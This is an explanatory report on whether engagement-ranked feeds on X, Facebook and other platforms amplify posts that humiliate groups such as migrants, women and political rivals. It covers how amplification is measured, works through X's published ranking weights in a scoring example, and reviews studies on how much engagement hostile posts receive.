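# Engagement-ranked feeds and the amplification of content that humiliates groups

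## What humiliation content is and how amplification is measured

Social media platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023) show each user a feed of posts chosen and ordered by software. Most of them rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the viewer is to like, share, answer or keep watching each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe such systems as treating a reaction to a post as a sign that the viewer wants to see it. Engagement is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. Because people also react to things they would never ask for, one worry is that ranking by engagement favours posts that invite contempt for groups such as women, Jews, migrants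 or supporters of a rival party.

Testing that worry requires defining humiliation content and what it means for a feed to amplify it. Few studies measure humiliation itself, so the proxies they use also need careful interpretation.

### The one who degrades, the target and the audience

Humiliation content consists of posts that present a person or group as inferior, contemptible or ridiculous. It involves someone who degrades, a target and an audience.

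In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defined humiliation as any condition or treatment that gives "a sound reason for a person to consider his or her self-respect injured" (quoted in Laing's *The harm of humiliation*, 2023). He distinguished between treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans, taking away their control over their own lives, and rejecting them from the human family. Posts most readily do the first and the last, as in a cartoon that depicts migrants as rats.

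Under this test, hurt feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for humiliation. A coder can therefore judge a post without interviewing the target, but still has to make the difficult judgment of whether it humiliates. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, objected that Margalit's clear examples do not help with disputed ones, where people read the same symbol in different ways. Margalit comes closest to an answer when he presumes in favour of vulnerable minorities' own interpretations of gestures aimed at them. That would be a reason for a study of feeds to include members of the targeted group among the people who label posts.

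Margalit also limited the theory to institutions, leaving out how individuals treat one another. Lukes doubted this distinction, remarking that Jews in prewar Austria or Poland were doubtless little impressed by the thought that the antisemitism around them was just a collection of individual opinions. A ranked feed makes the distinction even harder to draw, because individuals write the posts and a company's software determines how widely they are shown.

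Donald Klein, a pioneer of community psychology, included the audience in the "Triangle of Humiliation" he proposed in 1991. As Lindner (2000) explains in *The Relational Anatomy of Humiliation*, its corners are a humiliator who disparages, a victim who experiences the disparagement, and a witness who observes it and agrees that it is disparagement. Lindner, who drew on 216 interviews in Africa and Europe, points out that cases often don't fit this model. The target may laugh and make the humiliator look foolish, or a bystander may see a victim in someone who feels no injury.

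On Laing's account, humiliation consists in how a person comes to appear to others, so it can happen to someone who never learns of it. A man who believes a room is laughing with him, when it is laughing at him, has still been humiliated. Applying the concept to feeds requires this account, because people often don't see the posts that target them.

Humiliation content requires an audience, but the feeling of humiliation may not. The psychology paper *The Role of Witnesses in Humiliation* proposes that witnesses intensify the feeling, by making the slight seem more unfair and leading victims to take it more to heart, but are not a defining feature of it. When participants recalled past episodes, witnesses were as typical of shame and anger as of humiliation.

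The audience is also the corner of the triangle that a platform controls most. A ranker, the part of a recommender system that scores candidate posts and orders them for one viewer, determines how many people see an insult and who they are. Laing opens with a scene from Proust in which a woman named Rachel plants friends in a theatre to laugh at a nervous young singer. Others who knew nothing of the plan join in, and the stage manager lowers the curtain. Rachel had to recruit the first people to laugh, but an engagement-ranked feed can produce a similar audience without anyone's malice, by showing a mocking post to people whose past behaviour suggests they will react. The ranker takes the target's own response into account only if the target is also a viewer.

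Lukes calls it "ascriptive humiliation" when people are mistreated for what they are, such as their sex or ethnic origin, rather than for what they do. Lukes ties it to unequal power, so the term fits women, Jews and migrants better than supporters of a rival party, though the broader definition of humiliation content also covers those supporters. Members of a degraded group may also see the content. *Vicarious Group-Based Rejection* concerns people in this position, who see others reject members of their group but are not personally attacked.

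### Neighbouring notions and hard cases

An insult can pass privately between two people. Hate speech is a category in law and platform rules, usually tied to a list of protected characteristics, and some of it threatens or incites without ridiculing anyone. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of Twitter, sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, so coarse abuse does not automatically count as hate. Toxicity is a property of wording, which a classifier scores for rude, abusive or hateful language. Out-group animosity is hostility toward a group the author doesn't belong to. A tenant's bitter complaint about landlords is an example, though it may not degrade anyone.

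The boundary between humiliation and justified criticism will cause the most argument. Criticism addresses something that a person or institution did, and it can be harsh and public without humiliating. Klein's contrast between shame and humiliation, described in *Healing Humiliation* (Hartling and Lindner, 2016), helps somewhat. People who feel shame tend to believe that they brought it on themselves, while humiliated people tend to feel that others have treated them unjustly. But feelings alone cannot distinguish criticism from humiliation, since wrongdoers may also feel wronged when someone exposes them. A more workable test for a coder is whether the post would still have a point without the part that makes the target look contemptible. For example, a report that a minister lied would still have a point, but a looped clip of the minister stammering would not.

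Some posts remain hard to classify. A compilation of clips of migrants failing a language test, set to circus music with a friendly caption, is humiliation content in the full sense, even though it contains no slur, no threat and perhaps no false statement.

A post that shares abuse in order to condemn it is harder to classify. Its author does not present the target as inferior, so it falls outside the definition, but it still exposes more people to the original abuse. Researchers studying what authors express should exclude such posts, while those studying what audiences see have reason to count them separately.

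Whether a joke told within a group is humiliation content depends on who sees it. It may ridicule no one when the audience shares the group's identity. If a ranker then shows the post to outsiders, they may laugh at the group, which makes the same post humiliation content. A label based on the text alone would be the same in both cases.

Section 62 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* includes bullying in its list of "priority content that is harmful to children". The list matters for feeds because the Act also places duties on recommender systems. Content may count as bullying if it is "targeted against a person" and conveys a serious threat, "is humiliating or degrading", or forms part of a campaign of mistreatment. The section does not define "humiliating" or "degrading".

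Other clauses of the same section cover groups. One covers abusive content that targets race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment, and another covers content that incites hatred against people on those grounds. Race includes nationality, so these clauses can apply to many posts about migrants, but political allegiance is not listed. A cartoon that ridicules migrants in general targets no particular person, so the humiliation wording does not clearly cover it, and the group clauses apply only if it is also abusive or incites hatred.

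### What studies measure instead

Researchers using engagement data examine how posts' likes and shares relate to features of their text, such as mentions of a political out-group. These data show how people reacted to a post but not why they saw it. Milli and colleagues note that emotional posts might get more engagement simply because users chose to follow accounts that write them.

An audit infers how a system behaves from what it shows, usually without access to its code or data. For their audit, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. If a reader marked a tweet as political or social, they asked whether its author was "expressing anger, frustration, or hostility" toward a person or group on the left, then asked the same about the right. These questions capture an exasperated remark about a budget vote but can miss amused contempt, and they have no category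 for hostility to women or Jews as such. The team also put the questions to GPT-4, a language model, with broadly similar results, but the model received only text, without images, videos or linked pages.

Other audits use test accounts, also called sock puppets, which researchers run to record what a platform recommends. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) deployed 1,120 of them on X in November 2024, with a language model choosing each account's actions. They scored tweets with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, using 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. A polite but degrading video can score low on such a measure because its caption may contain nothing rude. The researchers also labelled a tweet polarizing if it distinguished between social groups and framed them in a moralised conflict, for instance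 through blame, threat or a story of victims and oppressors. This label may miss plain ridicule of one group and may include victims' sober accounts of persecution.

Platforms have their own measures. Twitter used a model that scored English tweets from 0 to 1 for "marginal abuse", meaning content at the edge of its rules. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) examines the model's tendency to overpenalize the groups that such a tool might protect. Counting what a platform removes is no more reliable. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* rechecked labelled tweets after five months and found that hate speech had disappeared only slightly more often than non-hateful tweets.

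Randomised trials often measure effects on viewers rather than the content of posts. A common outcome is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Guess and colleagues used it in their 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. A feed may keep showing a group's members to strangers as objects of ridicule without changing how viewers feel about the group, so a null result on this outcome does not rule out harm to the group.

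The table below shows how three of these measures apply to some difficult posts. The entries follow from researchers' definitions of each measure, and individual classifiers may behave differently.

| Post | Humiliation content? | Toxicity score of the text | Survey question on hostility to left or right | "Polarizing" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking video of migrants, friendly caption | Yes | Probably low | Probably no, unless readers see a political side as the target | Only if it sets groups in moral conflict |
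| Abuse shared in order to condemn it | No, though viewers see the abuse | Probably high if the text repeats the abuse | Possibly yes, because of the anger at the abuser | Possibly yes |
| Joke within a group that uses a reclaimed slur | Depends on the audience | Probably high | Probably no | Probably no |
| Angry criticism of a party's vote | No | Depends on the wording | Yes | Possibly yes |

### How a feed is built

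When a user opens the app, the system first gathers a candidate pool, the posts the ranker chooses from. The pool usually mixes recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which engineers call out-of-network content. Twitter applied its marginal-abuse score at this stage. According to *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Twitter removed tweets that scored above a tuned threshold from the out-of-network candidates, which did not affect people who already followed the author.

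The ranker next estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. Milli and colleagues report that Twitter's ranker covered ten actions in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranker combines these predictions into a single score, giving some actions more weight than others, and sorts the posts from highest score to lowest.

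This process can amplify humiliation content at more than one point. The ranker may place it above other posts, or the first step may bring in more of it from strangers.

### The amplification ratio

Amplification is how much more often a kind of content appears in a ranked feed than in a stated baseline feed:

Amplification = (rate in ranked feed ÷ rate in baseline feed) − 1

If humiliation content makes up 3% of the posts in a ranked feed and 2% in the baseline, amplification is 0.03 ÷ 0.02 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Zero means the shares are equal, and a negative figure means the ranked feed has a smaller share than the baseline.

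The idea comes from Huszár and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Their experiment covered 5% of all Twitter accounts, a fifth of which kept a timeline without algorithmic ranking. Each user saw only one kind of feed. Morosini and colleagues instead sent every test account to both, with four sessions a day on each feed, so they could compare the feeds within one account. They averaged the daily rates for each account before averaging across accounts, so each account counted equally. Reactions in one feed could have affected what appeared in the other, but the team expects any such spillover to make the feeds more similar and the measured ratio smaller.

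An amplification ratio doesn't show how common the content is. Going from 1 post in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is an amplification of 100%, and so is going from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. On many days, an account also sees no toxic posts in its chronological feed, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. Morosini and colleagues therefore subtracted the baseline rate from the ranked rate for daily comparisons. Small shares can still matter. Hate speech is a small fraction of tweets, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* finds that Twitter's scale makes its volume large and exposure to it routine.

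Researchers also use the word amplification for other quantities. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) divides the unique views a user's tweets receive in the ranked timeline by the product of the user's follower count and number of tweets. It counts the user as amplified if the result exceeds that of the median US user. About half of US users therefore count as amplified whatever the ranker does, and the measure doesn't compare their views with those they would have received in a chronological feed.

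### What a chronological baseline can show

The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from followed accounts, newest first. In the Twitter experiment that Huszár and colleagues describe, the baseline also included tweets that followed accounts had retweeted, so users could still see posts from accounts they didn't follow.

A chronological baseline holds the list of accounts a user follows fixed. Milli and colleagues collected, for 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown them and, at the same time, the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. If the ranked set contains more hostility, the user's choice of accounts cannot by itself explain the difference. The user's preferences still might because, as the team points out, someone may like the angrier posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to filter for them.

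Unlike its chronological feed, X's ranked feed, For You, draws on accounts that the user does not follow. The ratio that Morosini and colleagues report therefore measures the total change in exposure from switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone. Comparing only posts from followed accounts would come closer to isolating that effect. Chronological order is not neutral either, since it gives the most space to the accounts that post most often.

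Earlier recommendations also affect whom people follow. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, so the ranker influences the baseline over time. In the test-account study, recommendations influenced the baseline from the start, because the accounts chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. If recommended accounts post more degrading material than the accounts people would have found on their own, both feeds contain more of it and the ratio understates the platform's influence. The ratio also understates that influence if authors learn which posts the ranker promotes and write more of them, because a chronological feed would show those posts too.

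Most audits cover only the home feed, so even an exact amplification ratio can leave out much of what users see. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) recorded real users' browsing on X and found that participants saw an average of more than a thousand tweets each in a week, more than half of them outside the home feed.

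## How an engagement score can favour degrading posts

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, and it has also published the weights behind its ranking score. These weights can be used to work out when X's ranker would place a mocking post above a friendly one.

### The scoring rule

To score a post, the ranker takes a model's predictions of the viewer's actions, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

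Score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all actions

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights. Pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post have negative weights, so a post loses points if the model predicts that the viewer will take one of these actions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most major platforms use this kind of design and that Twitter was the first of them to publish its formula.

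The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Many readers missed this when X published its 2026 weights, and a claim spread that one report (−234) cancels 468 likes (0.5 each). X's developers added a correction the next day, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the code. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.012.

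*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a company blog's walk through the code, points out that the weights also compensate for how rarely people take some actions. So although a reply has ten times the weight of a like, X doesn't necessarily value it ten times as much.

### The published weights

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023 but published the weights in a separate file, because it adjusted them often. It had already updated that file once when Narayanan wrote *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The update may explain why two sources disagree about the weight of a reply. Narayanan gives it as 13.5, or 27 times a like. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, written within days of the release, put a reply at 27 retweets, which would be twice as much. Either Twitter halved the weight or someone confused likes with retweets.

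X began publishing a new system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) found 15 predicted actions in that version but no values for their weights. X published the values on 13 August 2026 and has changed some of them since. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release, reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in a release after 24 November.

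The table combines these sources with two others. Most of the 2023 figures come from *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide by the software vendor Tweet Hunter. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights in full.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, 13 August 2026 | X, after 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | not reported |
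| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 on original posts if viewer and author follow each other) | 20 between mutual follows; otherwise not reported |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | none listed | not reported |
| Quote | none | 5 | not reported |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute author | see above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
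| Block author | see above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls X's published code "redacted", like the 2023 version. The August release disclosed more, and X's head of product told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But nobody can learn from the weights alone whether mocking posts score well, because a post's score also depends on what the live model predicts from X's data about its users.

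### A worked example

Suppose the ranker must order two posts for one viewer. One is a neighbour's cheerful photo of a street party, and the other mocks migrants with clips of them failing a language test. The weights below are those of August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out every other action.

| Action | Weight | Friendly post: probability | Points | Mocking post: probability | Points |
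|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.130 |
| **Score** | | | **0.058** | | **0.190** |

The mocking post scores more than three times as high as the other post, even though the viewer is less likely to like it and six times as likely to reject it. Replies and quotes account for nearly all of its points. The score is the same whether the viewer would reply to join in the mockery or to object to it.

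The friendly post would rank first if the predicted chance of the viewer pressing "not interested" on the mocking post rose from the 0.3% assumed in the table to just over about 0.6%. Without that penalty, the mocking post would have 0.32 points. If p is the chance of a press, the two posts tie when 0.32 − 43.2p = 0.058, which gives p ≈ 0.006.

The threshold also depends on the weights. It would be about 0.65% under the 2023 weights, which had no separate term for quotes, and about 0.46% under the late-November weights, if replies and quotes still carry 5 points each. The November figure is lower because the "not interested" penalty has grown relative to replies and quotes, although it has shrunk relative to likes, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. X has also built labels for posts designed to attract replies. These labels may cancel the posts' reply points, and without those points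 the mocking post would score slightly below zero.

After adding up a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and it lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. If a stranger wrote the mocking post, its score would fall to 0.143, still well above that of a friendly post from an account the viewer follows. But if the viewer and the neighbour follow each other, the friendly post's score rises to 0.133, almost level with the mocking post's. The formula can therefore rank a mocking post above a friendly one, but whether it does depends on the weights and on how people react to such posts.

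### Why engagement and value come apart

Goodhart's law is the usual short explanation for why a proxy objective goes wrong. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. For example, replies might be a fair sign of interest across all posts but a poor one among posts that a ranker has selected for getting replies.

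In a simple model, a post's engagement is the sum of its value to the viewer and its power to provoke, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. When a post gets more engagement than the typical post, provocation accounts for half of the difference on average. A ranker that picks the posts with the most engagement therefore selects for provocation as strongly as for value.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a more general case, in which a person cares about many attributes but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes depend on limited resources. As the machine increases the included attributes, it eventually takes resources from the omitted ones, and under certain conditions the person ends up worse off than at the start. If the omitted attributes can fall indefinitely, the loss can grow without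 limit.

Screen space is the scarce resource in a feed, so the result carries over only if degrading posts earn more engagement than the posts they would replace. A feed also has a finite number of slots, so unlimited loss is an artefact of the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do better by revising the objective as they go, which is roughly what X does when it changes its weights. But revision helps only if someone notices the harm and the new objective reflects it.

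Neither argument explains why people engage with things they don't value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. If a post appeals to the impulsive preferences, the user keeps scrolling regardless of the considered ones. Otherwise, the considered preferences determine whether the user stays.

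A simplified version of the model shows how this misleads a platform. In it, a user's considered side wants to leave at once, but their impulsive side continues after each post with probability p. The user sees 1 ÷ (1 − p) posts on average, which is two if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9. The longer session looks like satisfaction in the data, although the user valued none of the posts. In the full model, a platform may be unable to tell from engagement data whether people value a feed or merely find it hard to stop using. Optimising for engagement can even backfire, because a user who expects to waste an evening may not open the app.

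Someone may watch a humiliating clip to the end out of contempt and wish afterwards that the feed had not shown it. Narayanan approved of the fact that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared not to predict whether people would pause on a tweet, because such predictions would reward content that people "can't help rubbernecking". X's August 2026 weights, however, add 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Taken at face value, ten extra seconds would add 0.04, almost as much as the friendly post gets from likes. X may rely more on such signals in future. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X's owner said in October that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading.

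Ranking can also change what authors write. Someone who posts a thoughtful criticism one day and a sneer the next can see which reached more people, and may write more posts like it. Others copy it. The platform then trains its next model on people's reactions to the new posts. Even if the ranker's weights never changed, it could show more humiliating content each year because authors would be posting more of it.

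Authors no longer have to learn by trial and error what scores well, because marketing firms now interpret the weights for them. Social Media Today told brands that divisive comments still bring more responses but are "a risky bet" because of the penalties for reports and blocks. Foreground Digital advised authors to avoid annoying people. Negative weights can therefore give authors a reason for restraint, but only toward people who see the post in their feeds.

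### The harm that no term counts

Goodhart's law and the two formal models would apply equally to clickbait or junk videos, where the viewer loses out. Humiliating posts differ because their target is usually someone other than the viewer. Every term in the score predicts the viewer's behaviour. Even a perfect measure of what the viewer wants, including their considered preferences, would leave out the harm to the target. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and pollution is the standard example.

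Personalisation can make the omission worse. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that a migrant would press "not interested" on the mocking post, and the other probabilities are unchanged. The post's score for that viewer falls to −0.54, which puts it at the bottom of their feed, but it stays at 0.19 for viewers who enjoy such clips. The migrant is then less likely to see the post, while its audience stays the same. On Laing's account, people can be humiliated without knowing it, so the migrant is still harmed.

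Targets who see the post have few ways to affect its score for others. According to Antipov, a negative reaction mainly influences recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. X designed this rule to stop organised groups from burying a post with mass reports. But if a woman opens a video mocking her through a friend's link and reports it, her report does not affect the ranking, though it may still reach X's moderators. If she replies to defend herself, the model may predict more replies to such posts from people like her, and replies have a positive weight in the score.

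X can also account for harm to targets through a separate set of visibility rules. These use labels for abuse and incitement to hatred, among other things, and can keep a post out of recommendations to people who don't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the viewer follows the author. The rules therefore protect targets least when a post is shown to the author's own followers, who may be the most receptive audience for mockery. The rules also depend on a post being labelled, and the clips of migrants contain no slur or threat that would obviously lead to a label.

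The stakes are sometimes physical. Amnesty International (2025) examined X's published recommender after the 2024 riots in the UK, which followed false claims that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out an attack. Mobs targeted mosques and refugee shelters as hateful narratives spread on X. The people inside were at risk even if they had never used X, and a score based on viewers' predicted likes and replies does not account for their safety.

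### The argument in four premises

The case against engagement ranking can be set out in four premises:

1. The ranker maximises predicted engagement.
2. Degrading posts earn more of the heavily weighted actions than comparable posts.
3. Ranking therefore shows them more than a baseline would.
4. Operators, viewers or targets do not want this.

If all four hold, the engagement objective is itself a cause of unwanted exposure to humiliation content, and changing the objective should reduce it.

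Premise 1 is a fair approximation for X, although later adjustments and visibility rules mean that the final feed is not simply the highest-scoring posts. For TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, the premise rests on more general descriptions, because those platforms have not published equivalent code. Premise 2 concerns behaviour, so researchers can test it with data on replies and shares, which do suggest that hostility toward an out-group attracts engagement. Researchers have to compare hostile posts with other posts on similar topics by similar authors, because otherwise a difference in engagement might only reflect political posts attracting more replies than holiday photos.

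Premise 3 does not follow from the first two alone. In the worked example, a small rise in "not interested" was enough to put the mocking post second. Filters could also remove such posts before they reach the viewer, and a chronological feed might contain just as many if the viewer follows people who write them. This premise therefore needs evidence from audits or experiments that compare whole feeds.

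Premise 4 contains an "or" because viewers, targets and operators can disagree. Viewers may react to posts they reject. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's For You feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Even if every viewer liked a post, its targets might object, and surveys of viewers would not detect this. Operators may dislike the content and still profit from the engagement.

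### Rival explanations

Humiliation content could be common in a feed even if the engagement objective did little to put it there.

An engagement score may favour degrading posts because viewers want to see them. Some people enjoy seeing a rival group ridiculed and would choose such posts on reflection. A ranker that served their considered preferences perfectly would still show them mockery, so replacing engagement with stated preferences would not help the targets. Researchers can test this explanation by asking viewers whether they want the posts they react to, but not by measuring engagement again.

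Whatever the ranking rule, a feed can also contain many degrading posts because the accounts a user follows write many of them. If 5% of those accounts' posts are degrading, about 5% of the posts in a chronological feed will be too. An amplification ratio largely corrects for this, except where people write degrading posts because the ranker rewards them.

Weak moderation is a third possibility, since a ranker cannot promote posts that moderators have removed. The 2023 release gave outsiders little evidence about this, because Twitter withheld most of its code for detecting violations. Lax rules alone would raise the amount of degrading material in both ranked and chronological feeds, so a gap between the feeds needs another explanation, such as the ranking itself or different filters for posts from strangers. Moderation and ranking can also both be at fault. Much of the content that humiliates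 groups breaks no rule that a moderator could enforce.

Finally, an owner may deliberately favour certain accounts or views. Messing found that Twitter's 2023 code included metrics on Musk's experience of the platform, which fed into the system for testing new features. The metrics show that engineers tracked the effect on his account, but they aren't evidence that engineers boosted it. The code also contained an openly acknowledged boost for paying subscribers, which could double a tweet's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. If subscribers posted more contempt than other users, that boost would have spread it regardless of predicted engagement.

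In its January 2026 documentation, X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs only the published code. A better test is to compare platforms with different owners. If engagement ranking amplifies the same kinds of posts on several of them, one owner's politics is an unlikely cause. Even so, an owner's choices are hard to separate from the engagement objective, because someone at X decided that a reply should be worth 5 points.

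## Whether hostile posts earn more engagement

The case against engagement ranking depends on the claim that degrading posts get more of the responses that ranking rewards, such as replies and shares, than comparable posts do. Researchers have tested this most often for hostility between political parties. Fewer studies cover posts about ethnic groups and migrants, and the best causal evidence concerns toxicity.

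### Posts about political opponents

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by US news media and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the other political side, such as "leftist" or a Republican senator's name, the words that referred to the poster's own side, and emotional words. They estimated how each count related to shares, adjusting for factors such as the account's number of followers.

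Each extra word about the out-group was associated with 67% more shares, compared with 14% for each extra negative word. Words about the in-group, the author's own side, made no reliable difference. Posts that mentioned only the out-group got more than twice as many shares as posts that mentioned only the in-group.

Rathje and colleagues describe the 67% as an increase in the "odds" of sharing, but they modelled the logarithm of the number of shares, so the figure is a percentage increase in share counts. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 167 with one out-group word and 279 with two. Odds are usually defined as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a post had a 10% chance of being shared, raising its odds by 67% would bring that chance to about 16%. The 67% is also an average, and the increase per word was much larger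 for politicians (99%) than for news media (41%).

Counting names does not measure hostility. One of the most shared posts only announced that President Trump had been impeached, while another urged Americans to watch "Joe Biden's latest brain freeze", which plainly humiliates him. The reactions suggest that ridicule was common. Each out-group word in a Facebook post was associated with nearly three times as many "haha" reactions for liberal media and about two and a half times as many for conservative media. According to the University of Cambridge's *Slamming political rivals may be the most effective way to go viral*, posters used these words almost exclusively to attack or deride.

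The finding may not apply to ordinary users, who lack the large followings and professional staff of news outlets and politicians. It also does not show how people respond when the target is a minority. Mocking a president is a normal part of politics, and someone who enjoys it may still recoil from the same joke about migrants.

### Moral and emotional words

In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues published a study of 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that expressed both moral judgement and emotion, such as "shameful", was associated with about 20% more retweets. The team called this "moral contagion".

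Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, challenged the method by testing a deliberately absurd predictor of sharing, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a message. A higher count predicted wider sharing in four of six collections of messages. People don't share messages because of these letters, so the count must have been correlated with something else that affects sharing, such as a message's topic, length or author. The link between moral-emotional words and sharing might have the same explanation.

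In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages, following a preregistered plan, and reported an increase of 15% per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories. FORRT's entry on the 2017 paper, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives the pooled estimate as 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 20%.

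The association has therefore been replicated, though it is smaller than first reported. But repeating the same kind of regression can rule out only a fluke, not a hidden common cause. The same objection applies to the 67% figure. Rathje and colleagues got similar results with three separate lists of out-group words, but major political stories may both name opponents and attract shares for other reasons. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to causes with 43,932 headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*. They found that negative language and identity language have separate effects that add together.

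Negativity alone does not reliably increase engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that, across six countries, negative news posts got 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other news posts, with no significant difference in shares. A report of a flood, for example, is negative but does not ridicule a rival. If hostile posts do get more engagement, it is probably because they have a target.

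### Posts that degrade groups

Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*, compared 991 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled hateful with 24,228 normal ones. The hateful tweets led to retweet chains averaging 22.5 tweets, counting the original, while the normal ones led to chains averaging 2.8. More than half of the tweets got no retweets, so a few widely retweeted ones account for much of these averages.

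After adjusting for features of the author and the tweet, the team reports that hateful chains were eight times as large as other chains, although the published coefficient gives a ratio of seven. That figure applies to tweets from unverified accounts with no link, image, mention or hashtag. For tweets with a link or image, the same model implies a ratio of about 4.7. Hateful tweets also had a smaller advantage when they mentioned a particular user, and the team takes this as a sign that hate against groups spreads further than hate against individuals. Because the label covers every kind of hate, the study cannot show whether contempt for women spreads as far as contempt for Jews.

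High engagement counts may reflect sharing by a committed minority rather than a general taste for hostile posts. *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (2018) found that on Gab, a network popular with the far right, posts by hateful users reached larger audiences, and other hateful users were the first to share them.

*ArabDiscrim* (2026), which covers a decade of Arabic Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, reports that discrimination posts averaged 284 reactions, comments and shares, compared with 162 for all posts. Discrimination posts also got 68% more comments and about three times as many angry reactions. But a post about discrimination may condemn it, and the angry reactions may be aimed at either the target or the racist.

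The same problem arises with 400,000 US tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) found that language likening immigrants to vermin, parasites or other animals was associated with more retweets, most strongly for liberal authors. The researchers read the liberal tweets that scored highest for such metaphors and found that some quoted conservatives to criticise them, while others turned the insult on opponents. For example, one tweet called Melania Trump, herself an immigrant, a "tick". A ranker that rewards predicted reposts could promote both the original insult and the posts condemning it.

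The result also depends on which kind of engagement is measured. In Mendelsohn and Budak's data, only the parasite metaphor was associated with significantly more likes, and some others, such as those describing migrants as commodities, were associated with fewer. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) found that hateful tweets that used logical arguments got notably more likes than emotive ones. Calmly expressed contempt may therefore be popular with readers while scoring low for toxicity.

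### Shares without views

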